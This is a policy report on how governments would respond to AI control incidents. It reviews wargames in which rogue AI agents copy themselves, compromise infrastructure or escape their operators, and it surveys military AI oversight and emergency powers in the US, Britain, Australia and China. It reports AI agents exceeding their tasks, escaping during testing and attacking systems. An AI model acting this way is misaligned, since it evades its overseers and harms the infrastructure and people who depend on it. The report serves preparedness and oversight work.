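Players identified several "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible for the incident. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems. They would also isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

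These measures make sense whatever caused the incident, but some could do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that uses it, or destroy evidence that the FBI needs. The list is still useful, because companies, police and civil agencies could do much of this work while the intelligence services were looking for the attacker.

### Shutting down the right machines

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but all four questioned whether the government could do this on a large scale. They asked for ways to stop only the riskiest machines. To do that, officials would need to know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable and how to stop each kind safely. The players had no such inventory, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which identifies water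 as important but doesn't specify which town's pumps to disconnect.

A selective shutdown would also need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the robots. Some of these companies would be abroad, since many robots are imported. Some players suggested building physical switches into the robots in case an attacker had already compromised the software. Two groups discussed the serious security and civil rights problems that such switches might cause. For example, a hacker could use a switch to stop every delivery robot in a city as easily as an official could.

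Smith and colleagues recruited their outside participants from universities and think tanks, and they mention none from the companies that would have to carry out the shutdown. The exercise is therefore good evidence that officials would ask companies for help, but it doesn't show how the companies would respond.

### The missing plans

Players thought the United States had not worked out how to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and had not built the means to do so. The 2016 cyber plan does not fill this gap.

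They also wanted a way to capture and study copies of an AI agent quickly, but were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or rely on AI companies, which employ most of the experts. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so responders would need a separate, secure way to communicate. All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a back channel to Beijing, similar to the incident channel the two governments have since announced.

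In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, almost rules out the latter option in his own paper. Players asked for rules of engagement for such an opponent, and for research into what goals a rogue AI might have and how to communicate with it.

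Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and players in both disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment that responders needed. They agreed only that the government should have a message ready.

### How strong is this evidence?

RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former officials.

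| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The third run was mostly a discussion among junior analysts. Everyone in the fourth was an official, and it is somewhat reassuring that they also argued over who was responsible and wanted better attribution.

The choice of departments may matter more than the numbers. RAND invited current officials from Defense, State, the Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies. Its list omits Homeland Security and Justice, the parent departments of CISA and the FBI, though former officials may have represented them. A group with so much foreign policy experience could be quicker than most to suspect a foreign government.

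The script also influenced the players. In the first turn, RAND's scenario had the government considering both military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so the players did not think of this choice entirely on their own. They might also have guessed that AI was involved, because they had accepted an invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can).

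The report records what players discussed, but nobody measured how well their ideas would work. In Eligible Receiver 97, by contrast, a team broke into real military computers. Smith and colleagues suggest running the game again with players who can attribute the attack quickly, to see whether this helps. Until then, the players' main request, for faster attribution, is based on their own judgement that it would lead to better decisions.

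### Cyber Surprise

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise left the cause open for longer. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter fasterplease, summarises RAND's report. In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the same White House committee. They learned that China had built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and that the United States was losing its secret access to Chinese networks as a result. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecoms companies, and others crippled systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon.

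The evidence suggested that Beijing was responsible but did not prove it. LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else might have taken advantage of the confusion. Many players nevertheless wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. If LING MAO had escaped, sabotage could have hindered its operators' efforts to regain control.

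In games run by CSIS, a Washington think tank, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was behind an attack (CSIS study, republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

The difference may come from the deadline. In Cyber Surprise, players believed they would soon lose an advantage for good, and several described their choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". An AI agent copying itself would put officials under similar pressure. They might then act on their first theory about the cause, so whoever briefs them first could have more influence than whoever is formally in charge.

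### Ministers and a national AI champion

The European exercises dealt with a crisis that built up gradually. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

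In one exercise, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The ministers' government had funded and publicly supported the company that made it. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that had the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. Ministers had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but they could not get the rival model recalled, because thousands of people might already have copied it.

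Participants in the European exercise spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues report that officials wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. Robot Insurgency avoided this difficulty by starting with 26 deaths and nationwide disruption. In its early hours, the water utility example would be more like the European exercise, with one failed control system and a cloud customer renting a suspiciously large number of servers.

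Ministers also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous FlowGPT was, because they had no reliable way to check it. One proposed remedy was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. However, the funding in the scenario also gave ministers a reason to hesitate, because acting against the company meant admitting their failure and damaging a strategic asset. An independent testing institute would be a better source of advice, provided it did not answer to the officials who had backed the company.

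Like RAND's American players, the European officials struggled to decide what to protect first. National agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. Participants found it more useful to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk than to issue broad public warnings or stay silent. They also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. They debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries.

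### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan team played the US government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the opponent as an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

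The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, in which China was preparing cyberattacks to slow the movement of US forces. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and five involved the newer AI layer, such as logistics software and prompt injection. A side won a target if it placed three more tokens there than its opponent.

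Red Kraken responded to the team's defences in each of three moves. When the team spread its tokens widely, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. When the team then protected the main transport sites, the agent attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software that connects shippers with terminals. Finally, it targeted the data that AI logistics tools use to schedule cargo.

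The rules explain part of this result, since an attacker who can respond to the defender's choices will usually find a weak point. The game also produced the port delays, so they are not a forecast. The public account comes mainly from the organisers because reporters had to leave the room so that the lawmakers could speak more candidly (Defense One, 2026). CSIS also has an interest in the method and recommends that Congress use AI-driven games to test bills, including with think tanks like CSIS.

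Like RAND's players, the lawmakers had to judge whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. They also had to decide how closely to work with private infrastructure companies. But they knew who their opponent was, and one team played the entire US government, so the FBI and CISA could not disagree. The exercise dealt with a state using AI as a weapon rather than a control incident.

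CSIS recommends mapping the commercial software and cloud companies that military transport depends on, and giving intelligence agencies AI experts who are "in-house or a phone call away". It also wants Congress to improve how federal warnings reach local defenders, including by restoring a centre that states use to share information about cyber threats. These measures mostly prepare for a response and would not change its command structure.

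| Exercise | Design and players | Thresholds | Leadership | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Four runs; 50 people, 17 of them officials | A Chinese attack would be an act of war | White House committee, by design | Players wanted partnerships with companies and a channel to Beijing |
| Cyber Surprise | Six sessions; analysts, experts, some former senior officials | Many players would escalate before settling the cause | White House committee, by design | Players wanted plans for working with allies |
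| European exercises | Three sessions; 15–20 senior officials in each | No agreed point at which attacks became a national crisis | National cabinet, by design | Ministers depended on what the developer chose to share |
| Red Kraken | Three moves; members of two House committees | Players weighed whether moving forces would deter or escalate | One team played all of Washington | Players had to decide how closely to work with infrastructure companies |

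### Who leads when several bodies respond?

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, a game run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and job losses, then turned into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND concluded that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies, and recommended designating clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. That advice also applies to the water utility example, which crosses twelve states, but RAND's summary doesn't name the agencies that should lead.

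FDD (2026), a policy brief from another Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous disruptions to computers, physical systems and public information. One observer said that government ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from Poland and others from their home countries, and they had trouble coordinating across time zones, a problem that a cabinet-level game in a single room would not reveal.

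RAND has run many more games of this kind. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 of them, including Cyber Surprise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. Complaints about missing plans recur, but they do not independently confirm each other, because RAND designed the games and some of the same people wrote the reports.

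Companies have taken part in some government exercises. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, lasted four hours and brought together AI experts and cyber agencies from several countries. SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* reports that it covered information sharing and better coordination between industry and government. The US Army later invited executives from 14 technology companies to join an exercise alongside Cyber Command, according to Breaking Defense. In that scenario, an adversary's AI kept adapting its attacks on military networks, and participants discussed whether people should be less involved in decisions during a war than in peacetime.

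AI companies also rehearse on their own. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecoms, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The companies are also planning how to educate Congress after a major incident. The article mentions no government agency taking part, so a developer's engineers and the FBI agents who need their help might still meet for the first time during a real emergency.

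## What if the dangerous system is the military's own?

If a dangerous AI system belongs to the armed forces or an intelligence agency, its owner would usually lead the response, hold most of the evidence and decide who hears about the failure first. The main US policy on autonomous weapons covers testing and deactivation in detail but does not require anyone to report a failure. Inspectors, legislators and independent testers can get access to some classified systems, but they often rely on insiders to tell them when something goes wrong.

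Suppose the AI agent in the water utility example had escaped from Cyber Command. Under the existing cyber plan, Cyber Command would lead the response on military networks, and the FBI and CISA would lead it at the utility. The two agencies would need secret records from Cyber Command, whose own agent had done the damage. A private developer might be just as reluctant to hand over its logs, but a judge can order it to. The government can resist such an order by arguing that disclosure would endanger national security.

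One advantage of military ownership is that a commander can order a unit to switch off its own system at once, without getting a warrant or negotiating with a cloud company.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by deciding where to switch the weapon on and for how long, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

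Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct such behaviour. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for deactivating its functions.

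Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years it had existed. A Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons, so outsiders could not tell whether the review was strict or rarely carried out.

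The directive also excludes autonomous cyber tools, as well as systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that breaks into enemy servers or one that sorts intelligence reports. Both are much more like the agents behind the 2026 incidents than a drone is.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators may know more than the public.

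Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that a hurried revision of the directive would shorten testing or weaken human control, and he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks to American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). His questions, listed by the Office of Senator Gallego, included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against US bases. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the human judgement standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would stop a future secretary from deleting the standard, but the word "appropriate" in it would remain vague.

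Military doctrine is already moving towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 in which future AI systems would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present systems.

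The June memorandum also requires the government to make sure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. But the developer may be the only one able to stop a failing system, as OpenAI was in July 2026 with the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. On a military network, the developer's engineers might recognise a dangerous fault and have to wait for an official's approval to act.

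The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, including malfunctions and attacks. Like the definition in CISA's exercise, this fits a control incident poorly. The public text never uses the term again, so the definition has no practical effect there.

### Who hears about a failure

Directive 3000.09 defines "failure" broadly enough to include coding errors, jamming and human mistakes, but it does not require anyone to report or investigate one. Other Pentagon rules do require reporting or investigation in some cases, depending on the harm.

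| Event | Who hears first | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that kills someone or destroys costly equipment | The service's safety office | A board that the service appoints |
| Friendly fire | The regional or functional commander | Officers whom that commander appoints |
| Possible violation of the laws of war | The chain of command | Commanders or military criminal investigators |
| AI agent exceeds its task on a military network | The network's defenders, if they notice | Probably the same defenders |

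Most of the investigators in the table work for the department that owns the system. They can start quickly because they have clearances and expertise that outsiders often lack. But they may have to criticise a programme that their superiors want to expand.

An agent that exceeded its task without killing anyone or breaking anything would be the easiest to miss. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so perhaps nobody had decided yet.

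### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failure of a highly automated US weapon came in the first weeks of the Iraq war. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Then an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired at it and hit a Patriot battery's radar instead. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

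The Patriot's software tracks airborne objects, classifies them by how they move and displays a symbol for each. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification request and received no valid reply. The crew then had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

A person therefore made the final decision, but with little information beyond the software's mistaken label. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and took no account of the weapons Iraq had. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to their headquarters and did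 not know the wider situation. The board also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in January 2005. It described the Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. The procedures suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 allied flights, so even a small error rate was dangerous.

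Directive 3000.09 addresses much of this with its rules on training, displays and realistic tests. Yet a Patriot defending a base could be exempt from senior review, because an operator supervises it and it fires at what it classifies as missiles. The Tornado crew's deaths also suggest that "human judgment" is a weak safeguard when the operator has a minute to decide and no information except what the machine provides.

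US Central Command investigated the loss of the Navy jet, while the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's overall performance and published only a summary. Only the British board answered to another government, and it existed because Britain had lost an aircraft. Even that board was not fully independent, since it had to judge the Royal Air Force's equipment and procedures. If an AI agent misbehaves inside an American classified network, there may be no foreign victim with a reason to investigate.

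### AI models on secret networks

General AI models are spreading through these networks. The GAO reports that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and the ones it examined included AI agents. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". According to NDTV, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. The tasks these agents perform on classified networks, and the actions they may take without approval, are mostly secret.

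Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave a rare public warning about the risk. ExecutiveGov reports that he told a conference in Florida to pay close attention to recent cases at three AI companies in which agents escaped during testing. About 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the network US agencies use for top secret information. Mathew argued that without clear limits on what AI agents may do there, one system's actions could affect every connected network.

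These connections also make it harder to know who is in charge. One agency's AI agent could damage another agency's files, and each agency would have a claim to lead the response on its own part of the network. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the evidence for days without knowing it. Analysts on a secret network might take longer to put the evidence together, because many of them may have no access to another agency's records.

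The Pentagon has adopted some useful controls. Since 8 September 2026, it has required a person to approve any AI-written change to safety-critical software and teams to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An investigator could use these records to find other software with the same fault. But the rules cover how people write software with AI and do not limit what a finished agent may do on a network.

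### Why civil reporting rules do not apply

Civil rules on AI incidents usually exclude military systems. Once the European Union's AI Act's rules for high-risk AI take effect, for example, a supplier will have to report serious incidents to a national authority, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. However, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited room to include them.

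Because of the word "exclusively", if a hospital and an army use the same AI system, the hospital's version remains under the act. But if the army discovers that the system exceeds its limits, the act does not require the army to tell anyone, and the hospital may go on using it.

US law divides responsibility in a similar way. CISA can order civilian agencies to fix their systems, but the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence have authority over the most sensitive military and intelligence systems. They could warn CISA about a fault, which would often be in everyone's interest, but secrecy rules might first require them to remove the details an engineer would need to find it.

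### Reasons to stay silent

An agency that uses a software flaw to spy on an enemy will lose its access if the manufacturer fixes the flaw. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software remains exposed. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before somebody stole the tool that exploited it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool against computers that had not installed the patch, and disrupted hospitals across England.

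The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its 2017 charter, the NSA and the CIA decide together with civil departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own earlier review. That share is higher than critics often assume, but it doesn't show how long the NSA used each flaw before disclosing it, or how serious the rest were.

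AI makes it harder to decide whether to disclose a flaw. An intelligence service might find a prompt that makes a foreign ministry's AI agent hand over documents, while American hospitals use the same model. Or the service's own hacking agent might exceed its orders during an operation abroad. In either case the developer would need to know, but a warning might expose the operation. The charter covers exploitable weaknesses in information systems. A hostile prompt probably qualifies, but it is less clear that a model's tendency to exceed its orders does.

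The agencies have a conflict of interest, but they sometimes disclose flaws anyway. They also protect American networks, and a flaw they keep secret can hurt their own side.

### Who can check a classified system?

Inspectors general can get closest to the evidence. The Pentagon's inspector general has cleared investigators and can examine classified programmes, often after a complaint from inside. The defense secretary may block an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but Congress must then be told. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others. An inspector general is more likely to find out later what happened than to help stop an AI agent on the first day.

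Congressional committees have the broadest legal right to know. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant failures, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation. But the agency initially decides what counts as significant. Committee members also have little time and can rarely discuss what they learn in public. The Institute for Law & AI has urged Congress to keep watching a new Pentagon steering committee, because its senior members might leave the difficult questions to subordinates. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the steering committee's plans.

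Congress can also have auditors examine the military. The GAO found that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts, and that a working council on responsible AI had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to the GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, though this proves little because the report had appeared only eight days earlier. The audit shows that outsiders can examine how the military manages AI in general, but it did not investigate a failure.

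**Independent safety reviewers** would be best placed to find a fault before it caused harm. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation reports to the defence secretary separately from the armed services, and approves test plans for the largest weapon programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half. The Senate's draft defence bill would let a proposed command for autonomous systems run its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The armed services already test their own equipment, but the command would need an outside check because it would also be under pressure to field its systems quickly. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants the command in place by October 2027,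 though support in Congress looks doubtful.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows how an independent reviewer can work with secret material. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee the plants where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board's staff can inspect the plants and see classified information, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations. The board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves. A similar board for military AI would also need the agencies to report control incidents to it automatically, because a network lacks the physical signs that an inspector can see at a plant.

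## How do other governments divide the job?

Britain and Australia both place the technical response to a cyber emergency inside a signals intelligence agency. In China, an internet regulator that answers to the Communist Party coordinates the response. In the European Union, national governments control the police and armed forces, while the European Commission has powers over the AI models that companies sell there. None of the four seems to have a public plan for who would lead in a control incident, though Australia comes closest to having the necessary legal powers.

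### Britain: lead departments and COBR

The British government decides in advance which department will lead on each kind of emergency. The environment department, Defra, leads if part of England loses its water supply, and the health department leads in a pandemic. In a smaller emergency, the lead department runs the central government's response itself. In a larger one, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister may chair it in the worst emergencies, and otherwise a minister from the lead department usually does.

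COBR has no legal powers of its own, but the ministers who attend it do, and they all answer to the prime minister. If the British police and cyber agency disagreed about disconnecting a hacked server, their dispute would go through fewer committees than one between the FBI and CISA.

The UK's cyber agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has been part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ since it opened in 2016. This is like putting much of CISA inside the NSA. The NCSC helps victims, warns other organisations and sorts incidents into six categories. In the most serious category, a national cyber emergency, ministers set the strategy through COBR, the NCSC coordinates the work across government, and the police investigate.

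The British arrangement removes one handover, because an NCSC engineer who finds something odd in a victim's logs can ask colleagues at GCHQ whether a foreign state is involved. The disadvantage, as with Clayton's task force, is that companies may hesitate to share customers' data. The NCSC also cannot order a private company to do anything.

The AI Security Institute is in a different department, the one for science and technology. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that developers have given the institute access to models before release, but that some risks appear only once people are using a system. The institute is not a regulator, and this access is voluntary.

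If the water utility were in England, Defra would lead on the water supply, the science department on AI policy, the NCSC on the technical response and the National Crime Agency on the search for a criminal. Each choice is sensible on its own, but Defra knows little about stopping an AI agent on cloud servers, and on the first day nobody could show that this was an AI emergency. Officials have to know what kind of emergency they face before they know who leads, so the lead-department rule is prone to the kind of gaps in government responsibility for AI that Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone examined in a 2026 report.

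British plans contain little about AI incidents. The government added AI to its public risk register in 2023 as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. The Alan Turing Institute has called for a dedicated plan, though its main concern was false information after events such as terrorist attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, existing frameworks for managing incidents do not adequately capture how autonomous systems fail.

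### Britain's emergency powers

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers than any single US law discussed so far. It defines an emergency partly by the damage threatened, including disruption to communications or to supplies of water, energy or money. The damage need not be deliberate, so the act could cover a control incident.

Ministers can have emergency regulations made if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. They could order a data centre in Manchester to disconnect its servers, let officials seize equipment, or help the armed forces deploy. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down.

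No government appears to have used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would therefore be drafting the first such regulations while an AI agent was spreading.

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". This seems too strong for a catastrophe already under way, when ministers could use the 2004 act. It is more accurate for the first hours of a smaller incident, when an AI agent is running on servers where it should not be but has not yet threatened serious damage.

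Ministers have narrower powers for some of these cases. They can direct an English water company to act in a civil emergency. If a judicial commissioner agrees, they can also give a telecoms operator a national security notice, which may require it to help deal with an emergency. The legal definition of a telecoms operator may be broad enough to include a cloud company. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let ministers give regulated companies binding directions on national security grounds.

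British soldiers help at home when a civil authority asks and a defence minister agrees. The authority normally has to show that neither it nor a private company can do the job in time. The soldiers generally have no more power over the public than any other citizen. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which can act against servers abroad.

### Australia's power to step in

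Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official in the Department of Home Affairs, brings together agencies, states and companies in a major cyber incident. The Australian Signals Directorate does the technical work, and the federal police investigate. The first two permanent coordinators were senior military officers, but the post is civilian and its holder does not command troops.

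The strongest powers come from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers water, energy, communications and data storage, among other industries. Suppose an incident is damaging such infrastructure and poses a serious risk to the country's stability, defence or security. If no other law offers a practical and effective response, the responsible minister can authorise the Department of Home Affairs to:

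- make a company hand over information;
- order it to do something, or to stop doing it;
- ask the Signals Directorate to work on the company's computers itself.

The last measure applies only to cyber incidents. It can be used only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and both the prime minister and the defence minister agree. The directorate's staff may then copy, alter or delete data and disconnect machines, but may not use this power to attack anybody else's computers.

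This would settle a question that the US plan leaves open. If the water utility were in Brisbane and a local data centre refused to disconnect the agent's servers, the government could order it to do so, then send in the directorate if it still refused. Since 2024 the first two measures have covered hazards of any kind, so officials could give an order without first showing that there was an attacker.

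Technology companies objected to these powers when Parliament debated them in 2021, arguing that government engineers who did not know a network could make an incident worse. This fear is reasonable. If the directorate wiped a server to remove an agent, it might destroy the only record of where else the agent had gone.

Owners of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects their services, and within 72 hours if the effect is smaller. Both deadlines are counted from when the owner becomes aware of the incident, so the rule would not have helped in the Medicare break-in. A 2024 law also limits how the government may use information that companies voluntarily give the coordinator, so that they have less reason to fear that a regulator will use it against them.

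Australian troops can bring water or engineers at a state's request. They get police-like powers to search and seize only if federal ministers have the force called out, usually to deal with "domestic violence", the constitution's old term for violent disorder. A water shortage alone would not meet that test. The national crisis framework assigns a lead minister to each main type of hazard, but AI apparently does not have its own entry. In November 2025, Australia announced an AI safety institute to test systems and advise the government.

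### What China's emergency plan says about AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, mentions AI once. It tells authorities to monitor "artificial intelligence security", along with the weather, earthquakes, epidemics, food safety, unusual financial movements and much else.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. It may be right about official thinking, since President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But AI is not among the plan's four classes of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. An AI agent that broke into servers would probably count as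 an accident, because that class includes cybersecurity and data security incidents.

Under the plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates the response to such incidents. The CAC is the internet regulator and also the office of a Communist Party commission. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, coordinates the response to major threats to social order. In the most serious emergencies, the party leadership and the State Council (the cabinet) make the decisions. They can set up a national command that includes officials from ministries, provinces and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces.

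The plan is more explicit about command than the US cyber plan. The province where a major emergency happens normally directs the response. If the emergency crosses provincial borders, the provinces respond jointly or the next level of government takes over. All emergency forces at the scene must follow the on-site headquarters' directions, though each still acts within its own chain of command. Officials must immediately report anything that might become a major emergency, even if it is below the usual threshold. This rule would suit the first hours of the water utility example, when the signs are small and scattered.

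Local officials may still hide bad news if they expect to be blamed for it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. The 2025 plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or omit reports, but it also holds local party leaders responsible for how they handle emergencies, so they have reasons both to report a problem and to play it down.

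### Who could stop a company in China?

Chinese officials can stop a company more easily than Western officials can. The plan allows governments to suspend business and production, and to requisition property, where the law permits. The country's cybersecurity law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on communications in a particular region. After riots in 2009, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the wider internet for about ten months. This shutdown was roughly the kind that Gruetzemacher puts in Class 1, but its purpose was political control.

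China is quickly developing rules for AI companies. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the guidelines identify "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Product recalls will also apply in high-risk industries, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*.

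The document that covers AI incidents most directly is a guide for generative AI providers, which a national standards committee adopted in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers the response from preparation to recovery. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. A company could use the guide on the first day of an incident, but it only makes recommendations to service providers and does not set out how the state would command a response.

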